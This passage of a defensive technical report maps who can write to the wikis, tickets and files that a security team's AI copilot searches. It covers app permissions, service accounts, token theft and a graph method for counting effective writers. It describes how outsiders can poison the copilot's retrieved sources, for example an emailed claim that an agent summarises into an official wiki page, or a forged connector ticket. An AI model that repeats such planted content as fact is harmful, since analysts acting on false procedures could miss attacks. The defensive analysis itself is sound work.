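Many of the accounts that can edit a company's wikis and tickets belong to programs. A connector may copy playbooks into SharePoint every night, a scanner may open tickets, and a planning app may update a shared file. Programs often do this through a service account, which is an account made for a program rather than a person. An access control list shows the service account as one direct writer, but many people may be able to control it, possibly including some who work for another company.

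### How a program gets the right to write

Programs reach the data in Microsoft 365 mainly through an interface called Microsoft Graph. As Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Permissions*, a study of Microsoft 365 apps, each installed program has its own identity in the organisation's directory, and its permissions belong to that identity. A program can get write access in four ways:

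- An application permission usually covers the whole organisation. The program works without a signed-in user, and an administrator typically has to consent.
- A delegated permission lets the program act for a user who has signed in.
- A permission for chosen sites gives the program access only to the sites that someone assigns to it.
- A stored token is a secret string that the program presents with each request. It carries rights that somebody granted earlier, and it often works for anyone who has a copy.

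With a delegated permission, Microsoft compares the user's rights with the program's and allows only what both include:

rights of program p acting for user u = rights of u ∩ permissions granted to p.

A note-taking app with a delegated right to edit can change the page on failed sign-ins when Ana uses it, because she can edit the page, but not when Farid uses it, because he may only read the page. The app gives neither of them new edit rights, but the people who control the app can become effective writers of the page. Microsoft prefers delegated access where possible and considers programs without a signed-in user a higher risk.

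The word "All" in a permission's name has two meanings. As a delegated permission, Files.Read.All covers all files the signed-in user can access, according to Microsoft's permissions reference. As an application permission, it covers files throughout the organisation. Anyone reviewing permissions needs to see the type as well as the name.

Google Workspace also compares a program's rights with the user's, but this check has had gaps. In *Beyond the Scope*, Wan, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined the functions Google offers to add-ons, small programs users can install in products such as Docs and Sheets. Using accounts with different roles, they tested 1,176 of 4,523 functions and identified 41 as risky, although the two kinds of problem they report total only 38.

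One gap let an add-on change protected spreadsheet cells that the owner had grouped, even though the ordinary editor who installed it could not change them by hand. Another 21 functions let an add-on change people's roles on a file without the administrator's knowledge. The researchers used only their own test accounts, so the results don't measure how often add-ons have done these things.

An add-on can also give someone write access that remains after the add-on is removed. If a user uploads a PDF and chooses to replace an existing file of the same name, Google keeps the old file's sharing settings. Wan and colleagues describe an add-on that creates a placeholder for an expected salary report and shares it with an attacker, who can read the real report once it replaces the placeholder. If the add-on made the attacker an editor, the attacker could presumably replace the report as well.

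### What the Microsoft Graph permissions allow

Permissions with similar names can differ greatly in what they let a program change.

| Permission | What a program can change |
|---|---|
| Sites.ReadWrite.All, application | Documents and list items on every SharePoint site |
| Sites.ReadWrite.All, delegated | Documents and list items that the signed-in user can also change |
| Sites.FullControl.All, application | Content on every site, and which other programs have access to it |
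| Sites.Selected, application | Nothing until someone assigns it a site, then the content of that site if its role allows writing |
| ExternalItem.ReadWrite.OwnedBy | Imported items in connections that the program created or has authorisation to use |
| ExternalItem.ReadWrite.All | Imported items in any connection, according to Microsoft's announcement of 2021 |

Practical 365's *Restrict App Access to SharePoint Online Sites* recommends the Sites.Selected permission for a program that needs access only to a particular site, for example to update a list there. An administrator first consents to the permission, which gives the program no access by itself. Someone then assigns the program to a site with one of four roles (read, write, owner or fullcontrol). The program must then present a token that contains the permission.

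Assigning a program to a site requires Sites.FullControl.All. A program with this permission can give other programs write access to any site, much as David can add people to SOC-Editors. Microsoft also has versions of the permission for single lists, folders and files. A program with the owner or fullcontrol role on a site can assign other programs to the lists and files inside it, so these roles deserve more attention than the write role.

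If a program has separate permissions for a site and for a list on that site, it keeps access to the list after an administrator revokes its consent for sites. To remove that access, the administrator also has to revoke the list permission or remove the program from the list.

A program with the ExternalItem.ReadWrite.All permission can change items that connectors import from other systems, such as the imported copy of a ServiceNow ticket, without having an account in the original system. The permission's reference page, *ExternalItem.ReadWrite.All*, lists item content, access control lists and external groups among the things the program can access or update. The program could therefore create a fake ticket and let the whole organisation read it.

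ServiceNow's settings, however strict, do not protect the connector's copy of a ticket. If someone changed the copy, an analyst who opened the original in ServiceNow would find nothing wrong, and the ticket's edit history would not show the change. The false copy would presumably last until the connector next updated that item.

Microsoft's documentation is less clear about how many connections the permission covers. Microsoft (2021) described it as covering any connection in the organisation, and introduced the narrower ExternalItem.ReadWrite.OwnedBy at the same time. The reference page, however, limits the application version to datasets that the program "is authorized to access". Unless an organisation has tested this with a harmless item, it is safer to assume the wider meaning. Each connection can also list additional programs that may write to it. An administrator should check this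 list even where every program has only the narrower permission.

### Copying read permissions can add a writer

To hide documents from analysts who aren't allowed to read them, the filter needs a record of who can read each document. The program that creates this record can also gain the right to edit the documents. Microsoft's SharePoint indexer needs application permissions, not delegated ones, to copy access control lists. Microsoft asks for Files.Read.All together with either Sites.FullControl.All or the narrower Sites.Selected. If the index should also respect SharePoint's own groups, such as Owners and Members, the administrator has to grant the site permission for both Microsoft Graph and SharePoint's separate interface.

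The indexer is only meant to read, but its Sites.FullControl.All permission lets anyone who obtains its credential use a different program to rewrite pages on every site. An organisation that turns on the filter to protect confidential documents may therefore give the indexer, and everyone who can control it, write access to those documents.

Suppose the company has 400 SharePoint sites and the copilot searches three. Sites.Selected can limit the indexer to those three, so a stolen indexer credential wouldn't expose the other 397. But if the indexer's role allows writing on the three sites, the credential can still be used to edit every SharePoint document the copilot can retrieve. Only the read role would prevent this. An administrator could try that role first and choose a stronger one only if the index doesn't receive the lists of permitted readers.

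Even a read-only indexer affects what the copilot finds. Its settings specify which library to copy and, optionally, which folder. Someone who can change these settings could point the indexer at a folder that all staff can edit, without changing any documents.

### Who stands behind a service account

An invented program named playbook-sync shows how many people can stand behind one entry in an access control list. Every night it copies the SOC's approved playbooks from a GitHub repository to a SharePoint library. Nobody else can edit the library, so W(d) for each playbook there contains only playbook-sync. The following people can control what it writes:

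- Jonas and Karin own the program's registration in the directory. They can add a credential, meaning a secret or certificate with which a program proves its identity.
- Four administrators manage programs for the whole company and can also add a credential.
- Six engineers, including Karin, can read the secret on the server where the program keeps it.
- Nine developers can change the script or the playbooks it copies. They include Jonas and three of the engineers other than Karin.

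The four lines add up to 21, but five people appear twice, so 16 people can write through the one account. If another company wrote the script or runs the server, some of its staff also belong on the list.

An intruder can add a second credential without disturbing the first, so the nightly copy can go on as usual. If Jonas signs in as the program with a new secret and changes a playbook, the library's version history will show playbook-sync as the editor. A developer who alters the script doesn't need a credential, because the program will run it with its own.

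When an engineer leaves, closing their account may not end their control of the program. They could have kept a copy of its client secret, which works until it expires or someone replaces it. A federated credential reduces this risk by relying on the identity of another trusted service, so there is no client secret to copy, but whoever controls that service can still act as the program. Microsoft requires a federated credential when the indexer uses SharePoint's own interface.

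Reviews of group membership can miss service accounts. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) asserts that programs in Microsoft's cloud can receive excessive rights outside the group process that people usually go through, but it does not measure how often this happens. If an administrator gives playbook-sync direct access to the library, a check of everyone in SOC-Editors will not find it.

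Some programs can write through other people's accounts. Longo and colleagues report that monday.com, a project management app, requests UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All, which they say would let it change how every user signs in. Erin can reset David's password, and a program with this permission could be in a similar position for everyone in the company. It might then be able to change any document that any employee can edit, even without a SharePoint permission. However, the paper's table of the app's most unusual permissions lists only the read-only version, so an administrator should check which one the company has granted.

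When a supplier runs an app, the customer usually cannot see who controls it. *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, USENIX Security 2022) examines this arrangement in Slack and Microsoft Teams. The apps run on their suppliers' servers, and neither platform receives the code. A supplier can change what an app does at any time, and users have to approve it again only if it asks for different permissions. The supplier's developers and anyone who breaks into its servers may therefore be able to write to sources at every customer that gave the app edit rights.

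Chen and colleagues found that when a user uninstalled a Teams app, the app kept the delegated permissions it had received through Microsoft Graph and could still send messages in that user's name. These messages looked the same as ones the user had typed, so a copilot searching the chat could not have distinguished them by the sender's name.

### How common broad rights are

Chen and colleagues collected the permissions of 2,460 apps in Slack's public directory in April 2021 and found that 563, or 23%, requested at least one permission to write on a user's behalf. The 23% excludes apps that could post only under their own name, although a connector might copy their messages too. The researchers could not calculate a comparable share for the 1,304 Teams apps they collected in November 2021 because Teams' directory didn't list delegated permissions.

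At the time, any user of either platform could install any app by default, and colleagues received no notice. Slack and Microsoft confirmed the researchers' attacks but did not classify them as security vulnerabilities, partly because they expected administrators to manage installations correctly. These figures describe the app directories of five years ago.

More recently, in September 2025, Longo and colleagues found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace. To learn which permissions the apps requested, they combined Microsoft's public data with automatic installations in a test organisation and a list of 285 apps at a university with more than 35,000 users. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, they had both a description and permissions for only 1,069 apps. Each of these had between 1 and 32 permissions.

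The researchers grouped the apps by purpose and looked for permissions that were unusual within each group. Three detection methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%. An app could stand out because it asked for unusually few permissions, and a broad right that many similar apps request would not look unusual, so the 13% is not the share of apps with too many rights. The paper does not give the overall share of apps that can write.

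Longo and colleagues checked eight apps more closely by hand. They say six had excessive or poorly justified permissions, but their descriptions criticise only four on these grounds. They consider the permissions of three others appropriate, and the eighth app requested too few for its purpose. One of the four, the holiday planner Vacation Tracker, had an application permission to change every user's calendar. Another, the desk-booking app Officely, asked for rights to delete messages and change the membership of chats across the organisation.

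Google's marketplace seems to have a similar problem. For *OAuthHub* (2026), researchers installed 62 Google Workspace apps and compared the permissions they requested with what their descriptions seemed to require. Most asked for general read and write access but needed only a small part of the data. Notability, a note-taking app, requested extensive write access to Google Drive although it needed to change only specific folders or file types. The researchers chose the apps for variety and inferred their needs without seeing the code, so the finding may not hold for the marketplace as a whole.

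The problem also affects programs that organisations run themselves in the cloud. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined serverless applications, which run on a cloud provider's machines without the owner managing a server. Of these, 18.8% had an unnecessary ability to gain further privileges. Organisations can run small scripts like playbook-sync this way, but the study did not test whether the applications could edit wikis or tickets.

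None of these samples comes from SOCs, and none measures how many apps can write to the sources a copilot searches. An organisation can get a better figure for its own Microsoft 365 data. The reference page on ExternalItem.ReadWrite.All recommends the command Export-MsIdAppConsentGrantReport, which lists the permissions granted to all apps in the organisation. An administrator can search the list for write permissions and check which of them give access to indexed documents. Confluence, ServiceNow and Google Drive need separate checks.

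The list may contain apps that no administrator ever approved. According to Longo and colleagues, users could install third-party apps themselves until mid-2025, when Microsoft changed its security baseline to require an administrator's approval. Apps installed before the change presumably keep their permissions until somebody removes them.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens from one supplier, Salesloft, to take data from many of its customers. Salesloft's product Drift is a chat agent that companies can connect to Salesforce, a system for customer records and support cases. Drift stored the tokens for these connections, so the attacker did not have to break into each customer separately.

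The attack began at the supplier months earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account of an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google:

1. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded content from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows.
2. The attacker then entered Drift's environment at Amazon Web Services and obtained customers' tokens.
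3. With these tokens, the attacker reached the customers' data through their Drift connections.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August, the attacker queried cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities in customers' Salesforce instances and exported large amounts of data. The attacker was apparently looking mainly for passwords and access keys. On 9 August the attacker also read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift app's tokens on 20 August.

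Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This is an estimate from a company that was investigating the attack and also sells security services. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the attack had affected them. CyberScoop reported data theft from hundreds of organisations.

The attacker wrote to Salesloft's own GitHub account by adding the guest user and the workflows. At the customers, Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker deleted query jobs, which would have shown the attacker's searches. The logs survived, and Larsen and colleagues mention no new or altered records. The incident is therefore a documented theft of data, but it does not show that anyone planted false text in a support case.

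Whether the attacker could have done so depends on what the tokens allowed, which isn't specified in these reports. A chat agent that saves its conversations in Salesforce cases would need some write access there. If a copilot searched those cases, someone with the agent's token could add a false one, and the customer would see only that its usual chat agent had created a record. Even a complete list of the customer's employees and their edit rights would not include the agent.

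### Programs that write back

A program can let someone write to a copilot's sources even when it works as intended. Chatlio, a service that Chen and colleagues examined, puts a chat window on a company's website and forwards visitors' messages to a Slack channel. If a connector copies that channel into the index, an anonymous visitor can write to the copilot's sources without a Slack account.

A program can also use another program's rights. Chen and colleagues built a test app with permission to send Teams messages on a user's behalf. The user had also installed an app for Bitbucket, a service that stores code. The Bitbucket app accepted a proposed change when it received a message beginning with "merge" and then the reply "yes". The test app sent both messages, and the same permission allowed it to delete them afterwards. If a SOC kept its playbooks in a Bitbucket repository connected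 in this way, a program with only chat permissions could change them.

Microsoft's Power Automate, which runs automated workflows across many services, could also start a workflow in response to a chat message. Anyone counting who can write to a playbook should therefore look for programs that accept commands in chat and apps that can send those commands. The researchers demonstrated these attacks in private workspaces several years ago, so the details may have changed.

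AI agents that write summaries can carry an outsider's claims into a source that only staff may edit. Suppose an agent reads the support queue every Friday and updates a wiki page titled "Known issues this week", which only Ana and the agent may edit. Victor can't open the page, but he emails the support queue to say that failed sign-ins from the payroll supplier's new servers are a known fault. The agent includes his claim in its update, and analysts can then read it on an official page.

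More generally, if a program writes document y from inputs x₁ to xₙ, and the text of each input can affect what it writes, then

W*(y) contains W*(x₁) ∪ … ∪ W*(xₙ).

The influence this gives a person depends on the program. If the agent published only the number of new tickets, Victor could raise the number by one but not choose any words on the page. He would have much more influence over the page if a language model wrote it as free text. The experiments with poisoned documents make it plausible that a summary would repeat his claim, but they measured answers to questions, not summaries that another copilot later retrieved.

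Removing the support queue from the copilot's index would not solve the problem, because the agent would still read the queue and write summaries of it to the wiki. A summary could be more misleading than the ticket, since it may leave out that the caller was Guest. As with Ben's article, deleting the ticket alone would not correct the wiki page, and previous summaries might still contain older versions of the claim.

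A supplier who speaks in a meeting can also influence the text in a folder that the copilot searches, without having an account, if an AI meeting assistant saves its summaries there. The sample collected by Longo and colleagues contains 37 apps that they classify as AI meeting assistants, about a fifth of which request more than ten permissions. Vizerto, an assistant in the same sample that answers questions about a company's business and products, can send messages to chats that a connector may copy.

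A copilot that searches its own earlier conclusions can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it wrongly closes an alert on Monday because of Victor's ticket and records the reason. On Tuesday it may find both the ticket and Monday's record, which seem to confirm each other although both come from one email. An organisation can prevent this by leaving the copilot's notes out of the index or storing them separately, where normal searches do not look.

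If the SOC wants the weekly page in the index, the agent could save each update as a draft that the copilot cannot search. Ana would compare the draft with the original tickets before publishing it. This would take her some time every Friday, but she could see that Victor's claim came from an unknown sender and could telephone the payroll supplier to check it.

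## How to work out the full set of effective writers

No single list includes everyone who can change what a copilot reads. The wiki has a list of editors, the directory has the members and owners of groups, and the list of installed apps shows which programs have write permissions. An administrator who read all three separately would not see that Erin at the help desk can change the page on failed sign-ins, so the organisation has to join the lists into one graph.

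The points of the graph are people, groups, programs, intake channels and documents. An arrow from x to y means that x can control or change y. Ana's membership of SOC-Editors is an arrow from Ana to the group, and the group's edit right is an arrow from the group to the page. The effective writers of a document d are then the people and programs from which a path of arrows leads to d:

W*(d) = all x with a path from x to d.

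The inputs are the index's settings, the access settings of every source, the directory's groups with their members and owners, and lists of the programs with write permissions and the people who can reset passwords or read secrets. The outputs are a list of writers for each document, a combined list for the whole copilot, and a separate list of open channels, whose users nobody can count.

### The procedure in six steps

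1. List everything the copilot can retrieve. The index and the connectors' settings are better evidence than the project plan. Include every folder from which new documents enter the index automatically. People often forget content that a colleague connected for a trial and never disconnected, and files that analysts uploaded themselves.
2. Read the edit rights in each source, because the index usually stores only read rights. A check of whole sites misses single files and libraries with their own permissions. It can also miss administrators. In SharePoint, site collection administrators bypass every other permission on the site, according to ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365.
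3. Replace each group with its members, and each group inside it with that group's members, down to the last level. The likeliest omissions are special groups without an ordinary member list, such as "Everyone except external users", and groups that exist only in Confluence or ServiceNow.
4. Add edit links, guests, apps and intake channels. Each open support address gets its own point in the graph. This step tends to miss people who received a link from someone other than the document's owner, and the supplier's staff who control an app.
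5. Add the arrows for control. They run from a group's owner to the group, from a help-desk worker to the accounts whose passwords she can reset, and from anyone who can read a program's secret to the program. Where a sync job copies one document into another, an arrow runs from the original to the copy. This step is the easiest to leave incomplete, because different systems record the different kinds of control.
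6. Search backwards from the documents. Start with a set that contains only the documents, add everything with an arrow into the set, and repeat until a round adds nothing. Anyone who stops after the groups and their members has found only the direct writers.

For the page on failed sign-ins, the first round adds SOC-Editors. The second adds the group's members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and its owner, David. The third adds Erin, and the fourth adds nobody.

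The search needs to check each arrow only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the graph. Starting from all the documents at once gives the write surface, while starting from a single document d gives W*(d).

Storing the arrow through which the search found each name lets you trace that person's path to the page and see which right to remove. Erin, for example, can reset David's password, David owns the SOC-Editors group, and the group can edit the page. Taking away David's ownership of the group removes both of them from the set, while taking away Erin's right to reset his password removes only her.

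### Control paths in BloodHound

BloodHound, a program from the security company SpecterOps, finds many of the arrows for step 5. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, have used its open-source version for years. According to Risky Business' *SpecterOps BloodHound Enterprise*, the commercial version collects data from Active Directory and Entra ID, Microsoft's two directories, and builds a graph of users, computers, groups and programs. The graph's arrows always point in the direction of an attack, so the backward search can use them unchanged.

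BloodHound draws several kinds of arrow that matter for a copilot's sources. One runs from the owner of a group or program to that group or program, and SpecterOps' *AZOwns* warns that ownership allows almost every kind of abuse. David would appear in the graph through this kind of arrow.

Some roles let people take over any account in the directory. SpecterOps' *AZPrivilegedAuthAdmin* explains that a Privileged Authentication Administrator can set or reset any sign-in method for any user, including the most powerful administrators. A second sign-in method on David's account would stop Erin from using it, but it would not stop someone with this role. If the company has two such people, the page on failed sign-ins has seven effective writers instead of five.

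BloodHound also works out arrows that no single setting contains. Holders of certain roles, such as Hybrid Identity Administrator, can add owners to all programs in the directory, according to SpecterOps' *AZAddOwner*. One of them could become an owner of playbook-sync, the invented program that copies playbooks every night, without ever having worked on it. A role held on a whole Azure subscription also applies to every resource inside it, according to SpecterOps' *AZOwner*. An owner of the subscription therefore controls a server in it where playbook-sync keeps its secret.

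The directories do not contain the edit rights to a Confluence page or a ServiceNow knowledge base. An organisation has to get this data from the sources and link it to BloodHound's graph through the accounts and groups that appear in both.

### Microsoft's reports on sharing

For SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft offers reports that help with steps 2 to 4. One gives the number of "total permissioned users" for each site. Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* explains that the system expands all groups, removes duplicates and counts the people who remain. These are the right operations, but the count includes everyone who can access anything on the site, even people who can only read.

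The number can also be much too low, because granting access to "Everyone except external users" or creating a sharing link does not automatically raise it. Microsoft treats both as potential exposure until someone uses them. If the SOC makes its site's group public, all 2,000 colleagues can edit the page, but the count may stay close to the three original members. An administrator also needs to read the separate columns for organisation-wide grants and links in the downloadable version of the report.

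These columns give only the number of such grants on a site, not the files they affect. The item-level report that Microsoft released in August 2026 lists those files in both SharePoint and OneDrive. Administrators can run it from the admin center or with a script. They need SharePoint Advanced Management, an add-on that is included with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence or can be bought separately.

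Microsoft previously hid details of individual files from administrators for compliance reasons and asked site owners to review them, according to its *Initiate site access reviews for data access governance reports*. Site owners' help is still useful because they are more likely than administrators to know who should edit a procedure.

The announcement of the item-level report does not specify whether it separates edit rights from read rights. Until an administrator has checked this, any file on the list may be one that staff can read but not edit. ShareGate's report on public groups does make the distinction, showing whether all staff have full control, edit or read permission. But ShareGate acknowledges in *Everyone except external users (EEEU) access details* that another of its assessments looks for organisation-wide access only at the level of the whole site. That assessment would miss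 a single library that is open to everyone.

Anyone who runs Microsoft's older reports by script should also check the commands. Microsoft's *Manage Data access governance reports using SharePoint Online PowerShell* gives the same command for finding sites shared with all staff and for finding single items shared with them. That command specifies the site version, so an administrator who copies it for both reports probably gets the list of sites twice. Both reports also cover only the last 28 days, so a folder that someone opened to the whole company in 2021 would not appear unless something had changed recently.

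### Why no algorithm can answer the general question

The backward search finds the people who can change a document under today's permissions. It is much harder to find out whether someone could ever gain the right to edit it through some series of changes the system allows. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

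Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each user, program or object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over whatever is in that column. A command checks whether certain rights are in the table and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or destroys users or objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to write to the file. A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that did not already contain it.

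The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell as a user who owns the user for the next cell. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's user has over itself. The user for the machine's current cell has an extra right that represents the machine's state. Each possible move of the machine becomes a command that checks and changes these rights.

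The right that stands for the machine's final state can enter the table only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine. An algorithm that could predict, for every permission system, whether a right would leak could also predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, so no such algorithm can exist.

Harrison and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out an answer for a particular system. They give an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but consider such systems unrealistic because even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. If nobody can create new users or objects, an algorithm can always answer the question, though it can take impractically long.

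Later researchers made the result more precise. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in a proof about how hard the one-change case is, which they corrected. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara reject the common belief that no algorithm can answer the question wherever owners may hand out rights. For the Graham-Denning scheme, a well-known set of such rules, they give an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input's size.

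Harrison and colleagues also recommend taking trusted users out of the table before asking whether a right can leak. Otherwise, if Ana may share the page, the answer is always yes, because she could share it with anyone. For the same reason, the backward search doesn't add an arrow from Farid to the page just because Ana could give him edit rights later. Her account has to stay in the graph, though, because anyone who can take it over can write as Ana without her consent.

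### The take-grant model

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, presented a system with rules simple enough for a fast answer. It became known as the take-grant model. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes it as a graph in which arrows carry rights, and users can change the graph by four rules:

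- Take: if x has the right "take" over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
- Grant: if x has the right "grant" over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- Create: x can create a new user or object and receive rights over it.
- Remove: x can delete rights that it has over y.

The SOC page example fits this model. Erin has the "take" right over David because she can sign in as him. David has the "take" right over SOC-Editors, and the group has the right to write to the page. Erin can therefore gain write access in two steps without anyone's help, first taking David's right over the group and then the group's right to write.

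If people cooperate, rights can spread much further. If every point in the graph is a user, p can obtain a right over q exactly when someone already has that right and a chain of "take" and "grant" arrows, each pointing either way, connects p to that person. For example, if Farid has only "grant" over Ana, he can give her rights but cannot take hers directly. But he can create a new object, let Ana put one of her rights into it, and take the right from there.

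Adding passive objects such as files to the graph complicates the conditions, but the time to check them still grows only in proportion to the number of points and arrows. This holds even though users can create any number of new objects. The four rules are fixed, whereas the commands in the 1976 proof could be anything.

Snyder also studied theft, in which someone acquires a right without any of its original owners granting it. The thief might still trick the owners into helping in other ways. For any right that someone can obtain, Snyder shows how to calculate the smallest number of users who must take part.

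If every arrow of control counts as a "take" right, W*(d) contains the people who can get the right to write to d by acting alone. In a knowledge base with an approval step, a contributor and an approver both have to act. A plain path search cannot represent this, because it either treats the contributor as able to publish alone or leaves the contributor out. It is better to list these contributors separately, as writers who need an approver.

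*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Purdue University, adds three extensions to the model and uses it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. It concludes that the extended model is suitable for this purpose.

### A graph that changes every day

An organisation's permission graph on a given day is finite, so the backward search always produces an answer. The undecidability result concerns what may happen later, when administrators add groups, install apps and change the rules. Those changes can make the answer wrong, so it needs a date. For example, the search may correctly find on Tuesday that five people can write to the page on failed sign-ins, but that list will be wrong on Wednesday if somebody adds the whole IT department to SOC-Editors to save time during an incident.

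The inputs also have different ages. Microsoft's report on site permissions contains data up to 48 hours old, and an administrator can run it again only after 30 days. If this report were the only source, a site that became public just after one run could go unnoticed for about a month. A graph built from Monday's list of group members and Friday's list of owners may contain a path that never existed, or lack one that exists now.

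A full search every quarter is a reasonable minimum, since Microsoft recommends running its permission reports that often. Some events justify an immediate search, such as a new connector, a group added to another group, or a new owner of a program that can write. Most other changes add or remove one person and can wait for the next quarterly search.

### Heat-ray and chains of account control

In *Heat-ray* (2009), Microsoft researchers Dunagan, Zheng and Simon measured how far such chains can reach. They studied what they called identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker takes over one computer and uses the accounts of the people signed in there. If one of these people is an administrator on other computers, the attacker takes those over too, finds more accounts on them and continues.

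The data came from a single large organisation and covered eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 91,563 accounts, 197,631 computers and 62,725 groups. Of its 4.5 million arrows, 3.7 million represented group memberships, and the rest represented sign-ins and administrators' rights over computers.

Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 computers at random from those where someone had signed in. They assumed that people would sign in to the same computers again, and found that an attacker could reach more than 1,000 other computers from 981 of the 1,000. In a second test with 100 starting points, they assumed that no sign-in recurred and that the attacker could use each sign-in only when it happened. The attacker still reached more than 700 computers within a day in the median case.

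Their program, Heat-ray, then searched for a small number of changes that would break the graph into pieces. In each of ten rounds it proposed 900 changes, and the researchers accepted those that would not keep people from doing their work, following guidelines they had worked out with the organisation's administrators. The first round led to only 78 changes. Of these, 69 were to automated scripts that signed in to many computers with powerful accounts, and the other nine removed administrator rights from very large groups. The researchers calculated that these 78 changes cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453, and that all ten rounds together cut it to 41.

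Simple rules of thumb did worse. Dunagan and colleagues ranked groups by the number of members times the number of computers they controlled, and removed the rights of 167 groups, which left 503 dangerous starting points. Limiting powerful accounts to one computer each left 776, and both measures together left 240. A right that looks harmless in its own list can be the link between two large parts of the graph.

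These figures are nearly twenty years old and describe control of computers in one organisation, so they are weak evidence of how many people can edit a wiki today. Dunagan and colleagues also counted how many computers an attacker could reach from a given starting point, whereas the search for effective writers works backwards from a document. But the study adds a kind of arrow that step 5 should include, because anyone with administrator's rights on Ana's laptop can probably act as Ana while she is signed in.

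### A company with 4,000 staff

An invented company shows how the total changes as an organisation closes its sources. It has 4,000 staff, and it wants 15 of them to maintain what its copilot reads. The copilot searches three sources that staff edit and a ticket queue:

- All 4,000 staff can edit a SharePoint site, because its Microsoft 365 group is public.
- 1,800 people can edit a wiki.
- 600 people can contribute to a knowledge base.
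- Another 60 people control service accounts that write to these three sources.
- The ticket queue accepts mail from anyone outside the company.

The 600 are all among the 1,800. The 60 and the 15 intended editors are all among the 600, and nobody is in both of those groups. Adding up the five groups of staff would give 6,475 people, more than the company employs. Together, the five groups contain 4,000 different people, because everyone in the smaller groups can also edit the site.

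The company now closes one source after another. Closing a source means that only the 15 may edit it by hand, but everyone who could read it still can. After each closure, the company repeats the search.

| What the company has done | Staff with edit rights or control of a program | Open channels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4,000 | 1 |
| Closed the site | 1,800 | 1 |
| Closed the wiki as well | 600 | 1 |
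| Closed the knowledge base as well | 75 | 1 |
| Removed the ticket queue from the copilot's normal searches | 75 | 0 |

The last 75 writers are the 15 editors and the 60 people who can write through service accounts. Those 60 lost their personal rights to all three sources, but their programs can still write there. A company that skipped step 5 would count only the 15 editors and think it had finished, missing the other 60 writers.

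The order of the closures matters a great deal. If the company closes the knowledge base first, the total stays at 4,000. If it then closes the wiki, the total is still 4,000, because everyone who lost the right to edit either of them can still edit the site. The company could spend months on these two projects without reducing the number of people who can write to its copilot's sources. For any set of sources with named writers,

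largest single group ≤ total ≤ sum of all the groups.

When the groups are nested, as they are here, the total equals the largest group, so closing any source except the one with the most writers has no effect on it. If the groups overlap only partly, closing a smaller one can reduce the total slightly. Suppose 100 of the wiki's 1,800 editors were contractors, not staff. The total would start at 4,100, and closing the wiki first would reduce it to 4,000.

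Closing the knowledge base first would still have some value. The number of people who can change its articles would fall from 600 to 75, even though the total for the copilot would not change. If the copilot uses those articles for its most serious advice, the company might reasonably start there. It should report both the total and the count for the documents that matter most.

As long as the copilot searches the ticket queue, all the staff totals understate how many people can write to its sources. Anyone can add text to the queue by emailing the support address, including the 3,985 people who lost their edit rights. The figure of 75 covers everyone who can write to the copilot's sources only once the company has removed the queue from the index or moved it to a separate one that analysts search deliberately. Even then, the company has to check for programs that copy text from tickets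 into the wiki, because they would still carry emailed text to the copilot.

### What a closure costs

Whenever write access is removed, well-meaning people lose it too. The 1,785 staff who lose the right to edit the wiki include the network engineer who knows that a server has moved and the payroll clerk who notices a wrong telephone number. If they no longer correct the page, the copilot will give analysts outdated advice even without an attacker.

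Suppose staff make 120 useful corrections to the wiki each month, and the 15 editors make 30 of them. After the closure, other staff have to submit the remaining 90 as suggestions, and each editor has to review six. At ten minutes per suggestion, that is 15 hours of work a month for the whole team. The delay may matter more than the hours. If the editors review suggestions only once a month, a correction waits about two weeks on average, which is a long time for a procedure that tells analysts whom to call during an attack. Some people will also stop reporting errors once they can't fix them immediately themselves.

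Removing the ticket queue from the index takes away a different kind of knowledge. Old tickets show how colleagues dealt with similar alerts and which ones turned out to be harmless, and much of this is never written into a procedure. Analysts can still search the tickets through a separate index, but they have to remember to do it and must treat the results as unverified.

The method that Dunagan and colleagues used for overly large groups can reduce these drawbacks. They removed the group's rights and gave them back to the accounts that had signed in to the computer. A company can do the same with its wiki by looking up who has edited the relevant pages in the past year. If 40 of the 1,800 have, it can ask those 40 what they changed and let the ones who maintain procedures keep editing. The total after the last closure would be somewhat higher than 75, but the people with the most useful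 knowledge could still write it down.

Write access that nobody uses is the easiest to remove. If only the 15 editors have ever changed the SharePoint site, limiting write access to them would disrupt almost nobody's work and reduce the total by 2,200. The wiki needs more care because people outside the team keep it up to date. The company could leave the wiki open, remove it from the copilot's index, and have the editors copy reviewed pages into the SharePoint site. Analysts would then have two versions of some pages, and the copilot would search only the older one until an editor copied the new one.

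## How large the write surface is in practice

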